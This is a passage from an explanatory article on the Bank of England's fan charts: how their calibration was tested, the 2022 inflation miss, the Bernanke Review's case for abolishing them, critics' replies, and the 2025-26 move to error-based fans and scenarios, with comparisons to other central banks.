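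Collecting twenty independent forecasts takes a long time. A central bank may publish a one-year-ahead forecast every quarter, but two forecasts made a quarter apart share three of their four quarters of shocks, so one surprise can push several outcomes outside the band. Avoiding overlap leaves one such forecast a year. For forecasts three years ahead, it leaves only ten in thirty years. Combining the records of several central banks adds limited independent evidence, because Bernanke found that their recent errors were large and correlated.

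Coverage also doesn't measure where outcomes fall inside the band. If 18 of 20 outcomes fall inside a 90% band but all are above its centre, coverage is 90% even though the forecasts were consistently too low. A fuller test scores each outcome by the forecast probability of that value or anything lower. In the inflation example, an outcome of 3% at four quarters scores 84%. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the scores spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a tenth of them below 10%, another tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on. Scores that bunch in the middle suggest that the fans were too wide, and scores that bunch at both ends suggest that they were too narrow.

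### Good marks for inflation, mixed marks for growth

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) tests the Bank of England's fans in this way, using forecasts from about 2004 to early 2025. Its three tests allow for the overlap between forecasts, and each judges all horizons together but weights them differently. The inflation fans passed all three, while the GDP growth fans passed only the one that gives more weight to near horizons.

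A pass means only that the evidence against the fans was too weak to reject them at the 5% level. With so few separate periods, a moderately bad fan could pass. Growth is also harder to test than inflation because statisticians keep revising it. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the Bank's growth forecasts look better against the first published figures than against later ones. The growth fan is meant to forecast the later, "mature" figure, so the choice of figures affects the test result.

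Good calibration isn't enough to make a fan useful. A forecaster could achieve it by publishing the same very wide fan every quarter, based on decades of past inflation. Aikman and colleagues therefore compared the Bank's fans with forecasts from quantile regressions, which estimate each quantile of future inflation directly from indicators such as oil prices, inflation expectations and job vacancies.

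The comparison scored each forecast by its probability density at the actual outcome. Suppose two inflation forecasts are both centred on 2%, one with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the other with a standard deviation of 2. If inflation turns out to be 3%, the narrower forecast has 1.4 times the density of the wider one. At 6%, the wider forecast has about 200 times the density of the narrower one. This kind of score therefore penalises a narrow fan far more in an extreme year than it rewards one in an ordinary year.

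For inflation, the fan charts scored better than the regressions in nearly every comparison, though the two scored about the same in the upper tail three years ahead. For growth, the regressions scored better in the tails at horizons of a year or more. Aikman and colleagues were still refining their models, so the growth result may change.

A fan chart's good average record can hide long periods of poor performance. Kate Barker, who was on the Monetary Policy Committee from 2001 to 2010, describes one in Aikman and Barwell's collection *The Bernanke Review*. In the early 2000s, Wallis criticised the inflation fans for being biased and too wide. Then the financial crisis produced outcomes that the fans had shown as improbable. The committee widened the fans during the crisis, but Barker recalls that it never seemed the right time to announce that the future had become less uncertain. A committee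 that is willing to widen its fans but not to narrow them will end up with fans that are too wide in calm years.

### The 11.1% peak

The largest inflation miss came in 2022. In February, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 7¼% in April. Inflation reached 11.1% in the autumn. A 90% band centred on 7¼% would need a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for its upper edge to reach 11.1%. In the inflation example, the standard deviation is 0.9 points at the same horizon of three quarters.

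Forecasts from mid-2021 were much worse, at more than 8 points too low. Under a normal distribution, even with a standard deviation of 2 points, the outcome would be that far above the forecast only about once in 30,000 forecasts.

One such miss doesn't refute a 90% band, because one outcome in ten should fall outside it. Aikman and colleagues tested a period that includes the peak, and the inflation fans still passed. But the chart doesn't show how the remaining 10% of probability is spread outside the band, so readers in 2021 couldn't tell from it whether a miss was likely to be half a point or eight points.

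The Bank of England attributes about half of the peak error to energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, argues that it is unfair to judge a forecast made under one set of conditions by what happened under another. This is a fair defence of the central path, which takes energy prices as given, but a weaker defence of the fan's width, which already reflects past surprises of this kind.

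Over the past decade, neither outside forecasters nor a range of statistical and economic models would have beaten the Bank's central forecasts. But the Bank's evaluation also found that it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015 and repeatedly underpredicted medium-term inflation after 2022. A symmetric fan around a central forecast that is too low will understate the chance of high inflation, even if the fan is the right width.

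### Bernanke's case for abolition

For his review, Bernanke conducted about 60 interviews, spent three weeks at the Bank leading up to its November 2023 decision, and compared the Bank with six other central banks. He argued that the fan charts have weak foundations, add little information and attract little public attention.

Bernanke accepts past errors as a defensible starting point, although they don't reflect later changes in the economy, in the shocks that hit it or in how the Bank forecasts. His main objection is that the committee then changed the width and skew with seemingly little or no data or quantitative analysis, so the finished chart looked more precise than it was. The committee also carried its settings over from one forecast to the next, so an old judgement could persist.

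The fans for different variables were also inconsistent with each other. A greater risk of very high inflation should also change the fans for growth and unemployment, but the committee did not adjust them systematically. A consistent set would need hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which Bernanke considered impractical. They may become practical, since his review recommends replacing the Bank's outdated forecasting software. Weather forecasters already run their models 100 times for a single forecast, though an economic forecast also contains judgements that staff would have to build into every run.

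Bernanke doubts that readers learn anything from the fans that they couldn't learn from the distribution of past errors and a few sentences about the risks. He recommends dropping the fans, along with the Bank's mean forecasts, which depend on the fans' width and skew.

Most interviewees from the media and financial markets thought fan charts did little to communicate to the public even the basic point that forecasts are uncertain. News reports rarely showed the charts, and some other institutions had already stopped using them.

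In their place, Bernanke proposes a regular section on uncertainty in the Bank's quarterly report. It could include a chart of past errors, a review of recent misses, a written description of the main risks, and scenarios. A scenario is a forecast based on stated assumptions, such as energy prices 20% higher than in the main forecast. Unlike a fan chart, scenarios can be used to compare the effects of different interest rates, or to show what would happen if the committee were wrong about how the economy works. Staff can also rerun an old forecast with actual energy prices to see how much of the error remains.

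Most of these objections are to the committee's adjustments rather than the chart. Bernanke's replacement comes close to keeping the fan chart, because a chart of past errors drawn around the central forecast is one. The argument about public attention applies to any fan chart, and interviews with journalists are reasonable evidence for it. The staff experiment by McMahon and colleagues is evidence for the fan chart, which helped people judge probabilities and kept their expectations closer to the forecast after the worst misses. But the participants were paid to look at the chart, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would notice it in a newspaper.

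### What the Bank watchers replied

Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses to the Bernanke Review from academics, market economists and former officials. In a later summary, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (2026), they list the retirement of the fan chart among the key themes. Several contributors agreed that the existing fan charts were poor, but few were happy to see scenarios replace them.

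Aikman's own objection is that it is not clear how outsiders could hold the Bank accountable for scenarios. With a fan chart, they can compare the bands with outcomes over many years and check whether the bands contained as many as they should have. This objection is partly too pessimistic. If energy prices happen to follow a scenario's path, anyone can check whether inflation did too, and the Bank ran similar checks on its old forecasts in its evaluation report. But nobody can check whether a scenario was as likely as the Bank thought if the Bank never gave a probability.

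Barwell argues that interest rates should depend on the mean of the distribution, not its most likely value. Scenarios can illustrate the risks but can't locate the mean. If the Bank says only that the risks are on the upside, readers will know that the mean is above the most likely value, but not how far above. Barwell concedes that the mean is extremely hard to estimate, but wanted the Bank to put more time into it instead of giving up.

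Charles Goodhart, another former committee member, argues that Bernanke's complaint applies even more to scenarios. The number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing a few is even more ad hoc than setting the skew of a fan. Some are also politically awkward, because a central bank can hardly publish one forecast for each candidate in a US presidential election. Goodhart expects the public and the media to ignore the outer scenarios and look only at the middle one, as they did with the fan. Publishing an even number of scenarios with no central projection would prevent this, but he thinks the "howl of rage" would make this option politically impossible.

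Barker agrees with Bernanke that the old fans have probably outlived their usefulness, partly because a very wide fan can make the Bank look as if it doesn't know what it is doing. The experiments on trust described earlier found little sign of this reaction. Barker also argues that scenarios can separate the kinds of uncertainty that a fan mixes together. But scenarios are less suited to showing uncertainty about how a shock that has already happened will work through the economy. For that, Barker would keep a central path and perhaps a redesigned fan.

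These views come from people who read central bank reports for a living, so they are weak evidence about the general public but better evidence that some readers used the fans. Shamik Dhar, an investment economist, still uses fan charts at work and blames the Bank for misusing its own. One distinguished economist, whom Aikman and Barwell don't name, doubted that any of this mattered much for inflation, because the Bank had misjudged the economy and would have based its decisions on the same judgements whether it published fans or scenarios.

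### Kept "for now"

In October 2025, Dhami and colleagues announced that the Bank would keep publishing fan charts "for now" around its central projections for inflation, GDP and unemployment. Past forecast errors would determine their width, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the fans. The central projection, previously the committee's best collective judgement, became a baseline that a majority of members considered reasonable. The Bank would include scenarios where they were useful.

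Within six months, the Bank had dropped the central projection. In February 2026 it had expected inflation to fall to 2% in April and stay close to that. Conflict in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and inflation in April was 2.8%. The April report had no central projection, only three scenarios called A, B and C. The Bank had left out a central projection only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic.

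Taylor gave the speech two months later, partly to defend the central forecast and the fan. Taylor argued that scenarios "cannot provide a baseline probability distribution", and that every scenario departs from some central case, whether or not the Bank publishes it. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because the forecast is still uncertain. Leaving the chart out may make the forecast look more precise, so that the Bank loses credibility over errors that were well within the normal range. Taylor accepted that the old fans mixed statistics with ad hoc judgement, and that the Bank lacked a separate tool for discussing extreme events.

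The April scenarios varied the path of energy prices and the strength of "second-round effects", the further rises in wages and prices that follow an energy shock. Each had three settings, making nine possible combinations, and the Bank published the three in which both rose together from mild to severe. Taylor reconstructed the forecast that the Bank would traditionally have called central, and it lay between scenarios A and B. A reader who assumed that the middle scenario, B, was the most likely, as Goodhart had warned readers might, would therefore have expected higher inflation than in that central forecast.

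Staff set Scenario C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options, which are contracts whose prices depend on how much traders expect energy prices to move. That percentile doesn't give a probability for the scenario's inflation, which also depended on the second-round effects. Taylor suggests publishing some guidance on how likely each scenario is.

### The fans of November 2026

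In July 2026 the Bank of England resumed publishing a central projection, alongside a milder and an adverse scenario. It warned that the three together did not reflect the full distribution of risks, and judged that the risks to inflation were on the upside of the central projection. The central projection put inflation at 2.1% at the end of 2027. By November, energy prices had risen again and the projection for the same date was 4.0%. Few readers who saw only a single line in July would have expected it to move so far in one quarter.

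The Bank of England's November report prints fan charts for inflation, GDP growth and unemployment, with the usual 30%, 60% and 90% bands. Staff set the width to match forecast errors from 2004 to mid-2026. They now leave out the pandemic instead of giving it a reduced weight. According to the report, the fans are not meant to show the skew of the current risks.

Readers have to get the skew from the text and from two scenarios. In the "adverse inflation" scenario, oil is about 30% more expensive on average than in the central projection, gas is over 50% more expensive and second-round effects are stronger. In the "weaker demand" scenario, energy prices match the central projection, but households and firms cut back and there are no second-round effects. The table shows inflation in the fourth quarter of each year.

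| Year | Weaker demand | Central projection | Adverse inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2028 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2029 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The adverse scenario for 2027 is 1.5 points above the central projection of 4.0%, while the weaker-demand scenario is only 0.4 points below it. Whether this amounts to a large upside risk depends on the scenarios' probabilities, and Barwell's objection is that the Bank doesn't give them. If each scenario has a 20% chance and the central projection 60%, the mean is 4.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.4, or about 4.2%. If the adverse scenario has a 10% chance and weaker demand 40%, the mean is just under 4.0% and the upside risk disappears.

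Readers can also mistake the highest and lowest scenarios for the limits of what is plausible. Suppose inflation at the end of 2027 is centred on the Bank's 4.0%, with the standard deviation of 1 percentage point that the inflation example used at four quarters. It would then have a 41% chance of falling below the lowest scenario, 3.6%, or above the highest, 5.5%.

The fan chart does not show why inflation might reach 5.5%. A firm that uses a lot of gas can learn from the adverse scenario that its energy bills and wage costs may rise together, which separate fan charts could not show. The fan chart and the scenarios give different information, so the Bank is right to print both. It would do better still to add rough probabilities to the scenarios, or to say how far the committee thinks the mean is from the central projection.

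The error-based fan avoids Bernanke's main criticism, because the committee no longer adjusts it without showing why. But the old fan's good test results don't apply to it. Aikman and colleagues tested fans that included the committee's judgements about width and skew, so their results can't separate the contribution of those judgements from that of past errors. Testing the new fan against outcomes since 2004 would be circular, because the forecast errors from those years determine its width. An independent test needs forecasts made after October 2025, and for three-year horizons it will take decades.

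For now, the record supports keeping the inflation fan chart, with a clear note that it shows past forecast errors, not current risks. The case for the growth fan chart is weaker beyond the near term.

### What other central banks publish

Bernanke's comparison used information from early 2024, when practice already varied widely. In 2023, the European Central Bank had gone back to symmetric bands based on past forecast errors. It also regularly shows how its projections would change with different energy prices or exchange rates, as Dhami and colleagues note. According to Taylor, it keeps a library of scenarios under continuous review, so that policymakers can use one quickly when a new risk appears. The Bank of England could keep a similar library to avoid designing scenarios at the last minute and to make its choice of scenarios less ad hoc.

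The Federal Reserve publishes ranges around its policymakers' median forecasts, based on past forecast errors. Its better-known display is the dot plot, where each dot marks the interest rate one policymaker considers appropriate. The spread of the dots shows disagreement rather than uncertainty, since policymakers can all agree and still be wrong. At the time of Bernanke's review, the Fed rarely if ever published alternative scenarios, although its staff prepared them for internal use.

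Sweden's Riksbank publishes a forecast of its own interest rate with a range of outcomes around it, as Taylor described in June 2026. Norway's Norges Bank was also publishing a forecast of its own rate when Bernanke compared central banks in 2024. Both banks occasionally published scenarios that included the interest rate response.

A scenario means something different when it includes the central bank's interest-rate response. All the inflation figures in the Bank of England's November table assume that interest rates follow the path financial markets expected. The committee's response would probably make inflation lower than the adverse scenario shows, as with the early fans that assumed constant rates. The Bank therefore adds simulations from one of its models, in which rates rise by an average of 0.7 points more in the adverse scenario than in the central projection. In Sweden and Norway,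 the scenarios themselves show both inflation and the response to it.
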